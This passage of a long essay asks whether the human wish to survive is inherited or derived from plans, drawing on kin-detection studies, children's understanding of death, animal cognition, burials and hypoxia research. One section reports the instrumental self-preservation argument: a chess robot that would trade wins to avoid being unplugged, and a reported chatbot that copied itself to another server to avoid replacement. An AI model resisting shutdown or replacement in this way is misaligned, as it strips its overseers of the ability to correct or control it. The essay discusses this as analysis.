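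Miller's best evidence came from twin and adoption studies, which find that political and religious values are moderately heritable, meaning that genetic differences between people account for part of the difference in their values. Genes can evidently affect how people feel about abstract things, but heritability doesn't show how they do it. Genes that make a man anxious could make him more afraid of dying, and also of flying and exams. As a sharper test, another reader of Turner's essay suggested looking for a genetic difference that changes people's attitude to one abstract thing and has no other visible effect. For death, this would be a variant whose carriers dread dying more than other people do but are no more anxious, cautious or gloomy about anything else.

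The general route may matter more than either side allowed. People who worry about the future, or who enjoy ordinary life, may take more care of themselves once they understand death. If they then raise more children, genes for worrying or for enjoyment will spread, and people will on average cling to life more strongly. This would not require a brain circuit that responds specifically to thoughts about death. The developmental version therefore allows that selection could have strengthened people's wish to live even if no gene produces that wish directly.

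### Bodily alarms and innate teachers

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought that Turner had overlooked how much machinery evolution had built before the cortex. Animals controlled their energy use and responded to injury long before they had large brains. The cortex receives signals from these older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, and learns to predict them just as it learns to predict sights and sounds. When a person imagines a dangerous-looking stranger with a knife, the cortex predicts bodily alarm, and the older systems respond. Because learning connects the concept of a knife to these systems, the concept can form anywhere in the cortex.

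Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked how anyone knew that it worked for abstract concepts. It probably works in part for death. Children tend to hear about death together with wounds, choking and frightened adults, so they could come to dread the idea by association. That dread should be strong for drowning and weak for dying in one's sleep, which predicts no bodily alarm. Yet a healthy woman who learned that she would die painlessly tonight would probably object. Her objection would need another explanation, such as losing everything she had expected to do tomorrow.

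Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposed that genes target learned concepts indirectly, through a simple innate circuit. This circuit responds to a rough cue and, during a critical period, trains a learned circuit that becomes much more precise. His main example is imprinting in birds. A newly hatched chick has a circuit that responds to roughly any large moving object that stays nearby, which in a normal nest is a parent. The chick learns what its parent looks like and afterwards follows only that parent. If a human or a glider is there during the critical period instead, the chick follows that. We should expect this mistake if the innate cue is simple and the chick learns the rest.

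Turner replied that imprinting begins with things an animal can sense, so it is not an example of genes reaching a hidden concept. He could not think of any cue that would reliably identify, for example, the thought that someone is cheating you. Another reader suggested several cues for death: it follows serious illness and pain, it resembles dreamless sleep, and it leaves others unable to do anything. Genes would only have to specify the concept roughly, the reader argued, because few others fit all of these clues. Turner thought that many of the clues were themselves concepts that genes would have to reach first. That is a good objection to using the idea of being unable to do anything, but a weaker one to using pain, because pain has its own nerves.

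Fear of one's own death poses a further difficulty, because a crude innate circuit teaches by example and a child never sees an example of its own death. A chick, by contrast, has its mother in front of it all day. A child may see dead goats and dead relatives, and an innate circuit could respond to their stillness, coldness or smell. This could teach the child to keep away from corpses, or perhaps from whatever killed the goat, but the child would still have to work out that it will die one day too, and that this would be bad.

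### How people recognise their siblings

Relatedness, like death, can't be seen, but selection has favored people who respond to it. Helping a brother spreads one's genes, while having children with him makes inherited disease more likely. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposes that the brain computes a "kinship index" for each familiar person, an estimate of how closely related they are to oneself. A high index makes people more willing to help someone and more averse to sex with them.

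The index has to depend on cues. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, who in ancestral conditions was almost certainly your sibling. Younger siblings can't use this cue for older ones, since they weren't born yet, so the researchers predicted that they would rely on how many years they had lived together while growing up. More than 600 people answered questions about their families, how much they helped a particular sibling, how disgusting they would find sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other people was.

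The answers fitted the prediction. Among people judging older siblings, those who had lived with the sibling for longer helped more and felt more disgust. Older siblings who had seen their mother with the new baby helped a lot and felt strong disgust, however many years they had lived with the child. In 128 pairs, seeing the mother with the newborn had a correlation of 0.32 with helping, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This correlation was still 0.22 after the researchers allowed for years together. Years together had a correlation of 0.24 with helping, but it fell to 0.04 after they allowed for seeing the mother with the newborn.

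Participants' beliefs about who was related to them mattered less than these cues. Even among people who believed that a sibling was adopted or a step-sibling, those who had lived with that sibling longer tended to help them more and feel more averse to sex with them. Earlier studies had similarly found that unrelated children who grew up in the same communal nursery seldom married each other, so knowing that they weren't related evidently didn't make them attracted to each other.

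Lieberman and colleagues also argued that children can't learn which cues go with relatedness. To learn this, a child would have to compare its relatives with other people, so it would already need to know who its relatives were. Parents could tell it, but if people relied on what their parents told them, their beliefs about who their relatives were should have predicted their feelings better than the cues did.

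The study compared existing families and did not assign children to them at random, so some other cue that goes with these two might be responsible. Only 16% of the older siblings had not seen their mother with the newborn, so the comparison depends on a fairly small group. Siblings who spend many years together might also help each other because they have become friends. This would not easily explain why people who had lived longer with an opposite-sex sibling condemned incest between others more strongly, while years with a same-sex sibling made no difference. That last result came from only 30 people.

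If the findings are right, genes can make people respond to an abstract relation that nobody can see. This counts against any claim that selection can only produce responses to concrete things like bears. But the genes did not produce this response by attaching feelings to the learned concept of a genetic sibling. If they had, learning that a brother was adopted should have changed the feelings much more.

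A fear of death that worked like kin detection would respond to cues of danger and be little affected by beliefs. Kin detection is a good model for the fear of heights, because many people feel frightened on a glass floor that they know will hold them. But it doesn't explain well why someone would want to see a specialist about a lump. Pyszczynski's lump was frightening only because of what he believed about it, so a fear that responded mainly to cues would have left him calm.

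### Working out that death would be a loss

There is a simpler explanation for that wish, which is that people derive it from their plans. The strength of such a derived desire depends on how much difference staying alive would make to the things the person cares about:

D = V(alive) − V(dead)

V(alive) is how well the things a person cares about are likely to go if she lives, and V(dead) is how well they are likely to go if she dies. Her reason to stay alive, D, is V(alive) minus V(dead). Suppose an architect cares equally about finishing a hospital and seeing her granddaughter grow up, and counts each as 100 points. If she lives, she has a 90% chance of finishing the hospital and an 85% chance of seeing her granddaughter grow up, so V(alive) is 175. If she dies, her colleagues still have an 80% chance of finishing the hospital, but she won't see her granddaughter grow up, so V(dead) is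 80. Her D is 95 points, and the hospital accounts for only ten of them, although it may take up most of her day.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, applied this reasoning to any goal-seeking system. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and that one of these is towards self-protection. His standard example is a robot that only wants to play chess. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot compares possible futures by how well they satisfy its goal, and it plays no chess in a future where someone has unplugged it. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 5% chance that someone will unplug it tomorrow. The risk reduces its expected wins by 50, so it should be willing to give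 up 49 wins to remove the risk.

The robot has a reason to avoid being unplugged even though it has no ancestors, feels no fear and doesn't value its own existence. It only needs to have a goal and understand that being unplugged would stop it from achieving that goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to his friends. People who understand death can reason the same way about themselves, so an inherited fear of death isn't necessary to explain why they want to live. One of Turner's defenders compared this to his arm turning into a balloon animal. He would hate that because he can see what he would lose, but nobody would suppose that evolution had given him a specific aversion to it.

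Cannell's version depends less on particular plans. He thinks the main human drive is for what he calls empowerment, meaning the ability to pursue many different goals. A dead person can't pursue any goal, so death is the least empowered state. In his view, a child who learns from other people that death exists is terrified at once, because the child already wants to be able to do things. Cannell points out that babies show no fear of most things that could kill them, and so need constant supervision. He allows for a few innate fears, such as a fear of heights, but thinks the general fear of death is learned and is much more useful than those, because it covers dangers that no ancestor ever met.

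Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has made Omohundro's argument more recently. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, from April 2026, he says that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. In a lecture in July 2025, he had described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers were about to replace it, and concluded that such systems want to survive like humans do. The essay points out that the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. This makes the example weaker evidence that the chatbot valued survival for its own sake, but it fits Hinton's argument, because the chatbot kept itself running to achieve the goal it had been given. If humans are similar, they too want to live because survival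 serves their other goals.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligence works in this way. She told Quanta Magazine that someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop him. This is true, but a cup of coffee is worth very little and the walk to the kitchen is safe, so D is tiny. People with more at stake do sometimes draw the inference, such as a father who gives up his motorcycle when his daughter is born. Mitchell's point is more serious if it is about how often people reason from their goals at all. Most people look both ways out of habit before crossing a road, so their caution isn't evidence that they have thought about their plans.

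The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that self-preservation can't be a mere subgoal. He belongs to a school that traces thinking back to the way living things maintain themselves. A cell must take in food and keep its membrane intact or it falls apart, so some things are good for it and others bad. He imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them, but which overheats when it does. Asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. In his view, a creature that really cared about anything would care first about existing and then about its tasks.

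Di Paolo's view resembles Spinoza's and shares some of its problems. His robot responds to its temperature, which is a proxy for its survival, and it could do this without any idea that it might cease to exist. Living things don't always put survival first either. Pacific salmon, for example, die after they spawn. Di Paolo may well be right that only creatures with fragile bodies care about anything. That would explain why a tired man wants to rest, but not why a healthy man can mind that he will die in forty years.

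### When the plans lapse

A derived desire to survive can last only as long as the things it depends on. Most people are less likely to lose it than the father who is waiting for his daughter's wedding, because they have several plans at once and start new ones before the old ones finish. If a woman has five plans, each with an independent 20% chance of failing this year, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

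But people often lose many of their plans at once. Severe depression can take away a person's interest in work, friends and food within a month, and a husband's death can end most of what his wife was looking forward to. A desire to survive that derived from those plans would then collapse, even after decades of stability, while an intrinsic one need not, because it never depended on them. An intrinsic desire might still weaken for other reasons, for instance if depression dulls every desire.

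The same reasoning can also favor death. If a woman in constant pain wants above all for the pain to stop, and no treatment works, V(dead) may be higher than V(alive). Even people whose plans are intact may have less reason to live than the number of their plans suggests, because others can carry out some of those plans. The architect's colleagues, for example, can probably finish her hospital without her. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger can pursue those goals alone. The philosopher Bernard Williams noted that some desires give no reason to live. A man may want his tooth fixed, for instance, only because he expects to be alive next week.

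A derived desire to survive would give way without inner conflict in some of the cases that the conflict argument relies on. If a mother wants to live mainly to see her son grow up, and he is drowning, staying on the bank wouldn't serve that wish. She can go in after him without overcoming a separate desire for her own life. She wouldn't be acting against her desire to survive, because that desire would be conditional on her son's survival.

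Cannell's drive for empowerment should be less affected when particular plans fail. A man who has just retired may have no plans for next year, but he might still want to be able to carry out any he makes later. On this view, his wish to live should weaken as he loses abilities, even if he is comfortable and cheerful. If people who can do very little want to live as much as anyone else, the drive for empowerment can't be the main source of their wish to live.

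A desire can also persist after its original reason is gone. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* that people first want money for what it buys, and that some come to want it for its own sake. Similarly, someone who has protected her life for fifty years for the sake of her children and her work may come to value being alive for its own sake, and still value it after the children have left and the work is over. Her desire would then be intrinsic and quite stable, even though she acquired it. So if people without plans still want to live, this is evidence against a purely derived desire, but not evidence for an inherited one.

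Young children would be more informative, since they have had little time to form such a habit. Turner's defender argued that if the aversion to death were hard-wired, children would dislike death as soon as they discovered it, but adults often have to tell them that it is bad and that it isn't a long sleep. Cannell, who also denies that the fear is innate, says that children find the idea terrifying as soon as they learn it. These claims can't both be true of the same children, but some of the disagreement may be about what counts as discovering death, because a child who thinks that the dead are asleep hasn't yet grasped what there is to fear.

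## When humans and other animals understand death

Children learn about death in stages. A boy of five may know that a dead hen will never walk again and still think that his mother can't die. Psychologists therefore split the adult concept of death into parts and test each one. The same split is useful for animals and early humans. Premise 2 of the concept argument is that, for nearly all of evolutionary history, human ancestors could not represent death. This could be true of some parts of the concept but false of others.

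### What children grasp first

Speece and Brent (1984), in *Children's understanding of death*, reviewed the research on three parts:

- Irreversibility: a dead creature cannot come back to life.
- Non-functionality: a dead creature no longer moves, breathes, feels or does anything else that living creatures do.
- Universality: every living thing dies.

They concluded that most healthy children in modern cities grasp all three between the ages of five and seven. Researchers now usually add a fourth, causation, which is an understanding of what makes living things die.

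The order in which children come to understand the parts of death is less certain. *Children's Emerging Understanding of Death* (Menendez, Hernandez and Rosengren, 2020) puts universality first and irreversibility second, both starting before age five. Most children then know by five that death stops the body, and by six that people die of causes other than old age. *British and Pakistani children's understanding of death* (Panagiotaki, Nobes and colleagues, 2014) found that children understood irreversibility early, but that their understanding of causation was far behind everything else. The 2014 study used a stricter standard for causation, since a child who named cancer as a cause of death got no points without mentioning what goes wrong in the body.

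Panagiotaki and colleagues interviewed 188 children aged four to seven in London and in two villages near Karachi. The village children regularly saw animals slaughtered, and many had watched a grandparent fall ill and die at home. When the researchers asked whether a dead person could ever become a living person again, 96% of the village children said no, compared with 80% of white British children and 74% of British Muslim children. The British Muslim children shared the village children's religion but not their experience of death, so experience is a likelier explanation for the difference than religion. Yet only 52% of the village children said that all people, animals and plants die, fewer than in either London group. Seeing many deaths seems to have taught them that death is final before it taught them that every living thing dies.

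### Sleep and death in Berlin and the Amazon

In *Children's understanding of death as the cessation of agency*, Barrett and Behne (2005) argue that one part of the concept of death, the understanding that dead animals can no longer act, is an evolved ability. A child who mistakes a live snake for a dead one may die, while a child who mistakes a dead snake for a live one wastes some attention or perhaps loses a meal. Selection should therefore have favoured children who could tell the living from the dead but needed strong evidence, such as a cut throat, before they treated an animal as dead.

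One study included 69 children from Berlin preschools and 53 children of the Shuar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon who hunt and garden. All were between three and five years old. An experimenter used realistic models to act out stories in which a person, a chicken or a big cat either went to sleep or died violently, and told the child which had happened. The child then answered five questions about whether the person or animal could move, be afraid, hurt the child, notice a noise, or move if the child touched it. The correct answer to every question was yes if the person or animal was asleep and no if it was dead.

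Four- and five-year-olds in both places said yes much more often about the sleepers. Three-year-olds leaned the same way, but the difference could have been due to chance. Shuar children see far more animals killed than Berlin children, so Barrett and Behne expected them to be ahead if children learned the distinction from watching deaths. They found no difference between the groups and concluded that the ability is a product of natural selection that develops reliably in very different surroundings.

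The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it included only 12 Shuar three-year-olds and 13 four-year-olds, too few to reveal a moderate difference. Children might also need only a few examples to learn from, and a child in Berlin will have seen some dead animals, such as flies and roast chickens. Barrett and Behne concede that a more general mechanism, which treats things as agents only while they behave like agents, could explain their results. They also didn't ask whether the dead lion would get up tomorrow. The Pakistani children's greater experience did seem to help with that kind of question.

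Zaitchik and colleagues (2014) describe young preschoolers' idea of death as an end of existence, which falls far short of understanding that a body's parts work together to keep it alive. But a crude category of dead things may have been enough for selection to act on. If genes reliably help to build that category, they might also attach a feeling to it, which would weaken the developmental version of the concept argument. However, the ability that Barrett and Behne propose concerns other creatures, and helps a child decide whether to back away from a snake. They also suggest that if selection never favoured understanding that death is inevitable, people may grasp this late or not at all.

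### The least an animal has to understand

In *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, the philosopher Susana Monsó (2019) asks how little an animal could know and still understand death. Psychologists distinguish seven parts of the scientific concept of death, and Monsó's minimal concept keeps two of them, non-functionality and irreversibility. To have the minimal concept, an animal must also have expected the creature that died to behave like a living thing. This can be any behaviour the animal knows about, such as eating or grooming, so a monkey with no idea of digestion need not realise that digestion has stopped.

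Monsó thinks universality isn't necessary for a concept of death, because "dead" would keep its meaning if scientists found that some people never die. Anyone who heard that Smith had died would still know what had happened to him.

An animal can tell corpses from living animals without having a concept of death. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, but they are responding to oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off. If an experimenter puts oleic acid on a live ant, the others carry it out too, even though it is moving. Rats will bury an anaesthetised rat or a piece of wood if it smells of decay. An animal with a concept of death could recognise death from different cues, respond to it in different ways, and find out that it had made a mistake.

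Monsó doesn't think irreversibility is the harder requirement, even though it seems to involve thinking about the whole future. According to Undark's *Book Review* (2025) of her book *Playing Possum*, she holds that an animal only has to move a creature from the class of things it expects to behave normally to a class of things it doesn't. This may make the requirement too easy to meet, because an animal that has stopped expecting anything from a corpse might have no view about whether the corpse could recover. A review for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS) raises the related problem that Monsó doesn't settle what belongs to the concept of death itself and what belongs to a particular animal's way of thinking about it.

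### Apes, elephants and foxes

Chimpanzee mothers sometimes carry a dead infant for weeks. At Bossou in Guinea, one carried a mummified body for 68 days. She may have expected it to revive, or she may have known that it wouldn't and been unable to leave it. When an old female died in a Scottish safari park in 2008, her companions inspected and groomed her, a male attacked her body, and the group avoided her sleeping place for several days. This suggests they noticed a great change in her, but they may not have thought it was permanent.

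African elephants touch and smell the bones of other elephants. In an experiment in Kenya, they spent more time on an elephant's skull than on the skulls of a buffalo and a rhinoceros, but they did not prefer the skull of their own family's dead matriarch to those of other matriarchs. They were evidently interested in elephant remains, but they may not have connected a skull with an elephant they had known.

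In *Death is common, so is understanding it*, Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020) argue that researchers pay too much attention to grief, because an animal can understand a death without minding it. A leopard sees far more death than most people in cities do, and usually has no reason to mourn. On the American radio programme Science Friday, Monsó discussed the opossum, which goes limp and gives off a foul smell when a predator threatens it. She thinks this display shows that predators recognise a dead animal as something cold and smelly that doesn't breathe or react. Selection would not have produced such a detailed act unless predators responded to the details.

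But they might respond to each detail separately. A coyote that drops an opossum because it smells rotten may be reacting to the smell much as an ant reacts to oleic acid. Foxes provide somewhat better evidence. In 1975 two American biologists reported fifty staged encounters between captive red foxes and ducks. The ducks went limp when a fox seized them, and 29 survived the initial capture. Foxes with more experience killing ducks apparently learned to kill some immediately. This is closer to correcting a mistake about whether a duck is dead, but the foxes may only have learned that limp ducks can escape.

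Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró conclude that the minimal concept of death should be fairly common in nature, but they don't claim that any particular species has it. The specialists they criticise are more cautious. One review named great apes as the most likely to have parts of a humanlike concept, but said this hadn't been proven yet. If humans and chimpanzees inherited the minimal concept from their common ancestor, who lived at least six million years ago, human ancestors have had it for about 240,000 generations of 25 years. The observations of chimpanzees are consistent with this inheritance but don't establish it.

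### From other deaths to one's own

A creature could have the minimal concept of death and never apply it to itself. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró describe how it might come to do so. After seeing a leopard kill a companion, it could conclude that the same may happen to anyone who meets a leopard. If it realizes that it might meet one too, it understands that it *can* die. Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró doubt that any animal without language could go further and understand that it *will* die, whatever it does.

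A desire to survive requires only the first of these beliefs. A man who thought he would live forever unless a leopard caught him would have even more reason to avoid leopards than someone who expected to die anyway. Knowing that death is inevitable can help people prepare for it, for instance by providing for their children, but it can't help them avoid it. So early humans could have wanted not to be killed even if they didn't know that everyone dies.

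This makes premise 2 harder to defend, but doesn't show that it is false. No observation has shown that a chimpanzee or an elephant applies the idea of death to itself, and a monkey that sees a leopard attack can learn to fear leopards without thinking about its own death. Some chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins and crows recognise themselves in mirrors but, as Varki concedes, that doesn't prove that they have the kind of self-awareness they would need to apply the idea of death to themselves.

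The most demanding version of the premise, which says that a creature must understand that death will end its own experience, is too strict, because many people who expect an afterlife plainly want to live. Among the Vezo of Madagascar, whom Panagiotaki and colleagues discuss, seven-year-olds say that the dead neither breathe nor remember. Older children and adults agree about breathing but believe that the dead still remember and know things. In the Mexican city of Puebla, Menendez and colleagues report, most of the children who celebrate the Day of the Dead say that dead relatives came and ate the food left out for them, although the same children know that the dead don't eat.

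### Burials and the time available to selection

Burials can give only a latest date for when humans began to understand the deaths of others, because people may have understood death long before they dug graves, and most early graves have vanished. The last column below gives the reproductive advantage that a gene would have needed to go from 1% to 99% of copies since that date. It uses the same simple model as before, in which a gene with a 1% advantage takes about 920 generations to spread that far.

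| Site | Approximate age in years | Generations of 25 years | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panga ya Saidi, Kenya | 78,000 | 3,100 | 0.3% |
| Skhul and Qafzeh, Israel | 100,000 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| Rising Star, South Africa (disputed) | 240,000 or more | 9,600 or more | 0.1% or less |
| Sima de los Huesos, Spain (disputed) | 430,000 | 17,200 | 0.05% |

At Panga ya Saidi, people laid a child of about three in a pit in a cave. At Qafzeh, somebody placed deer antlers with a dead child, and at Skhul a dead man was found holding a boar's jaw. People might get rid of a body for hygiene, but hygiene can't easily explain objects like these. At Sima de los Huesos in Spain, a pit at the foot of a shaft contained the bones of at least 28 people. Some archaeologists think people dropped the bodies in, but accidents, carnivores or mudflows may have brought them there.

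The dispute over the Rising Star cave concerns *Homo naledi*, a species with a brain about a third the size of a modern human's. Its bones lay deep in the cave and are between about 240,000 and 335,000 years old. In 2023 a team led by the palaeoanthropologist Lee Berger claimed that *Homo naledi* had dug graves there. The reviewers found the evidence inadequate, and other specialists replied that water or shifting sediment could have moved and covered the bodies. An independent analysis published in 2024 found no sign in the soil that anyone had dug and refilled a pit. Berger's team published an expanded version of its study in 2025, which persuaded some reviewers, but other researchers remain unconvinced.

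*Homo naledi* was probably not an ancestor of living people. If it did bury its dead, either two lineages came to understand death separately or their common ancestor already understood it. In the second case, the understanding is much older than the graves. The same two explanations are possible for Neanderthals, who buried some of their dead and whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500,000 years ago.

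Even if understanding began with the Kenyan burial, an advantage of 0.3%, or three extra surviving children per thousand, would have been enough for the gene to spread. This assumes that 1% of people already carried the gene and that its advantage stayed constant. A new mutation would take longer and would probably die out by chance while still rare. Under these assumptions, selection has had time to act on simple inherited differences in how people respond to the thought of death. It is unclear whether it did, because burials show that people understood the deaths of others but don't show how they felt about their own.

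### Was the knowledge of death once harmful?

Varki and Danny Brower proposed that selection long acted against the knowledge of death. In their view, this knowledge could persist in human ancestors only because a capacity for denial appeared in the same individuals as a full understanding of other minds.

Varki lists several signs of this denial. People ignore medical advice and rebuild their houses where disasters have destroyed them, and almost all religions include belief in an afterlife. He also points to a gap of more than 100,000 years between the first modern humans and clear signs of modern behaviour, and suggests that it may reflect a long and unstable transition. All this is compatible with his hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. Nicotine addiction makes it hard for smokers to follow medical advice, for example, and people rebuild where they own land and have relatives.

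A more serious difficulty is that the hypothesis requires two traits, full understanding of other minds and denial, to arise together by coincidence. Suppose each trait depends on one copy of one gene, and the two genes are on different chromosomes. A person with both genes who has children with someone who has neither will pass both to only one child in four. In a population of constant size, parents have two surviving children on average. The first people with both genes would need more than four surviving children for the combination to spread, because children who inherited only one of the genes would, in Varki's account, be worse off than their neighbours. If the traits depended on many genes, the combination would break up even faster.

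Gradual evolution would avoid this problem, since selection could have weakened the fear at each step. Varki acknowledges this but asks why, if so, only one species evolved this way. Other possible reasons include the demands of a large brain and the lack of a language in which to compare beliefs. He also mentions the objection that sexual desire should have overridden the fear. He accepts that Neanderthals, who buried their dead and must have looked after injured members of their groups, may have had an advanced understanding of other minds, but suggests that they came close to the barrier without crossing it.

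The biologist Lonnie Aarssen (2010) proposes in *Darwinism and Meaning* that anxiety about mortality helped people to reproduce. He thinks human ancestors probably knew they would die long before this troubled them, and that the fear spread later because it made them want children, who seemed to offer a way of leaving something of themselves behind. He cites experiments in which reminders of death increased people's desire for children, in some studies more among men than women. The experiments did not measure whether these people went on to have more children. Even if Aarssen is right, he describes a fear of leaving nothing behind, which differs from a desire to survive. A man whose fear faded when his son was born might care less about his own life afterwards.

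Children's fears partly test Varki's premise that understanding death is terrifying. For *Death Understanding and Fear of Death in Young Children*, Slaughter and Griffiths (2007) interviewed 90 children aged four to eight and asked their parents how anxious they were in general. Children who better understood death as a biological event were less afraid of it, even after the researchers allowed for age and general anxiety. This also counts against Cannell's claim that children are terrified as soon as they grasp what death is, though a single interview could have missed a brief initial shock. Varki could reply that modern children have inherited the capacity for denial, but then the finding can't support his hypothesis either, and he needs evidence from minds without that capacity.

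An animal that clearly knew it would die, and still bred normally without any sign of denial, would be strong evidence against Varki, but nobody knows how to show that a creature that can't talk has this knowledge. A more practical test would compare people within a population that uses little contraception. If those who fear death most have fewer surviving children than equally healthy and prosperous neighbours, that would support Varki's account of the fear, while having more would support Aarssen's.

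## The dangers that the body detects

A woman choking on a piece of meat panics before she has time to think about death. Physiologists have found many separate sensors, for acidity, heat, pressure, particular smells and so on. These respond to the kind of sensory cue that Turner thought genes could reach, and some deadly conditions hardly affect any of them. Nobody has yet found a general detector of dying, though a brain could in principle contain one. It would respond to the signs of every mortal danger with the same urge to stay alive, and an animal that had it would have something close to a desire to survive, even without a concept of death.

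### Why people feel short of breath

The desperate urge to breathe comes mainly from high carbon dioxide rather than low oxygen, even though a brain without oxygen fails within minutes. The body produces carbon dioxide as it uses oxygen and gets rid of it by breathing out. The neuroscientist John Wemmie, in GBH's *What makes you feel fear* (2013), describes the body as "not so good" at detecting low oxygen but very good at detecting high carbon dioxide.

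Carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, and nerve cells in the brainstem respond to the acidity. The amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain, also responds to carbon dioxide. *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress*, a short review of breathing and panic, estimates that the amygdala is about ten times less sensitive to the gas than the main sensor in the brainstem. Sensors in the neck, the carotid bodies, respond to low oxygen by making a person breathe harder. But breathing harder also removes carbon dioxide, which weakens the stronger urge to breathe that carbon dioxide causes.

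On the ground, carbon dioxide is a good proxy for suffocation. When a person is trapped under water or choking, their oxygen falls as their carbon dioxide rises. Except on high mountains, human ancestors rarely encountered air that was low in oxygen but still let them exhale carbon dioxide normally, so there was little selection pressure for an equally strong warning of low oxygen.

### Feeling well at altitude

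Aircraft quickly take people to heights where carbon dioxide is no longer a reliable proxy for a lack of oxygen. Shaw, Cabre and Gant (2021), in *Hypoxic Hypoxia and Brain Function in Military Aviation*, give typical pressures of both gases in arterial blood. Below 5,000 feet, oxygen is at 80 to 95 millimetres of mercury and carbon dioxide is at 40. Between 15,000 and 20,000 feet, oxygen drops to 30–40 and carbon dioxide to 25–30. A carbon dioxide sensor therefore signals less danger than usual while the brain is running short of oxygen.

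Aviation doctors use "time of useful consciousness" for how long someone with hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, can still do their job effectively and safely. CFI Notebook, a flight-training site, gives it as one to two minutes at 30,000 feet and 30 to 60 seconds at 35,000 feet. A pilot may stay awake for longer than that and feel fine. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns pilots that loss of judgement is usually the first sign of hypoxia, and that some people in altitude-chamber tests feel euphoric when they can no longer write their names legibly.

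In *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure*, Hanakova, Socha and colleagues (2026) tested 23 healthy young people, 17 of them active pilots. None had formal training in recognising hypoxia. Each breathed ordinary air through a mask for 15 minutes, and later spent 15 minutes at a simulated 20,300 feet, without knowing which session was which. At the simulated altitude, 13 people reported that they were hypoxic and the other ten never noticed. Five people had also reported hypoxia while breathing ordinary air. Anxiety was no more common at the simulated altitude, with four people feeling anxious in each session.

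The volunteers found breathing less comfortable at the simulated altitude, typically by 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, and the discomfort grew with time. Tiredness may explain part of this, because the altitude session always came second. Low oxygen seems to produce a mild signal, very different from the feeling of choking, that many people don't recognise.

Aircrew can learn to recognise hypoxia. According to *Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms*, the US Air Force analysed 656 cases of hypoxia in flight. Of the 606 crew members who had trained in an altitude chamber, 3.8% lost consciousness, compared with 94% of the 50 who hadn't. The true effect of training is probably smaller, because untrained people might never notice or report mild hypoxia, so their recorded cases would mostly be severe. Still, nearly a quarter of the aircrew recognised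 their hypoxia from what they had felt in the chamber.

A navigator who puts on her oxygen mask because her fingers tingle is acting on a belief about what the tingling means. Tingling is not unpleasant enough to make anyone grab a mask. Her training gave her a reason to act on it, but only because she already wanted something that passing out would prevent. She may want to live, to bring the crew home, or just to follow the drill.

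### Panic without an amygdala

If fear of dying had a single source in the brain, damage to that source should make people fearless in every kind of danger. The amygdala long looked like a possible source, partly because of a woman researchers call SM. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, damaged her amygdala on both sides. University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that she showed no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films, and none when somebody held her up at knifepoint.

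In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) had SM and identical twin sisters with similar damage each take a single deep breath of gas containing 35% carbon dioxide. This normally causes a brief feeling of suffocation, and in some people a panic attack lasting about a minute. The researchers expected the women to stay calm, because Wemmie had found that the amygdala in mice detects carbon dioxide and produces fear. But within seconds SM was grabbing at the mask and crying for help.

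All three women panicked after inhaling the carbon dioxide, and Jarrett (2013) reports in *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* that they panicked again when the researchers repeated the test. Ordinary air from the same apparatus did not make them panic. Only three of 12 healthy volunteers panicked after inhaling the carbon dioxide. If patients and healthy people were equally likely to panic, there would be only about a 4% chance that all three patients would be among the six people who did. But three patients is a very small sample, and two of them are identical twins, so the results are stronger evidence that people can panic without an amygdala than that they panic more easily than other people.

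Before the test, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts beat faster, while the patients showed no signs of nervousness. Anticipating the gas and breathing it evidently affect the brain by different routes, and the damage had blocked only the route for anticipation.

*The amygdala differentially regulates defensive behaviors evoked by CO2* reports that mice with damage to the amygdala jumped frantically in air with 10% carbon dioxide, while intact mice did so only at 20%. The damaged mice did not jump when they smelled a predator or heard a sound they had learned to associate with something unpleasant. These results fit Feinstein's suggestion that a healthy amygdala restrains panic about carbon dioxide, even though it helps produce fear of outside threats.

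Changes in the body other than a rise in carbon dioxide can also trigger panic. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues gave the twins isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race. One twin rated her breathlessness at ten out of ten and had a panic attack. The other felt her heart pounding and was somewhat anxious, but reported no breathlessness and did not panic. Breathlessness alone may not explain the difference, since all 15 healthy women who took the same dose felt some breathlessness and only four of them panicked.

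After the carbon dioxide test, all three patients said that they had been afraid of suffocating and dying, according to Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"* (2013). The gas therefore made them think of death, though they presumably had not expected the test to kill them. SM had been in far more danger from the knife, but seeing and understanding that danger was not enough to frighten her. She may still have wanted to avoid being stabbed, since a person can prefer to avoid something without being afraid of it.

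### Survival circuits and the approach of danger

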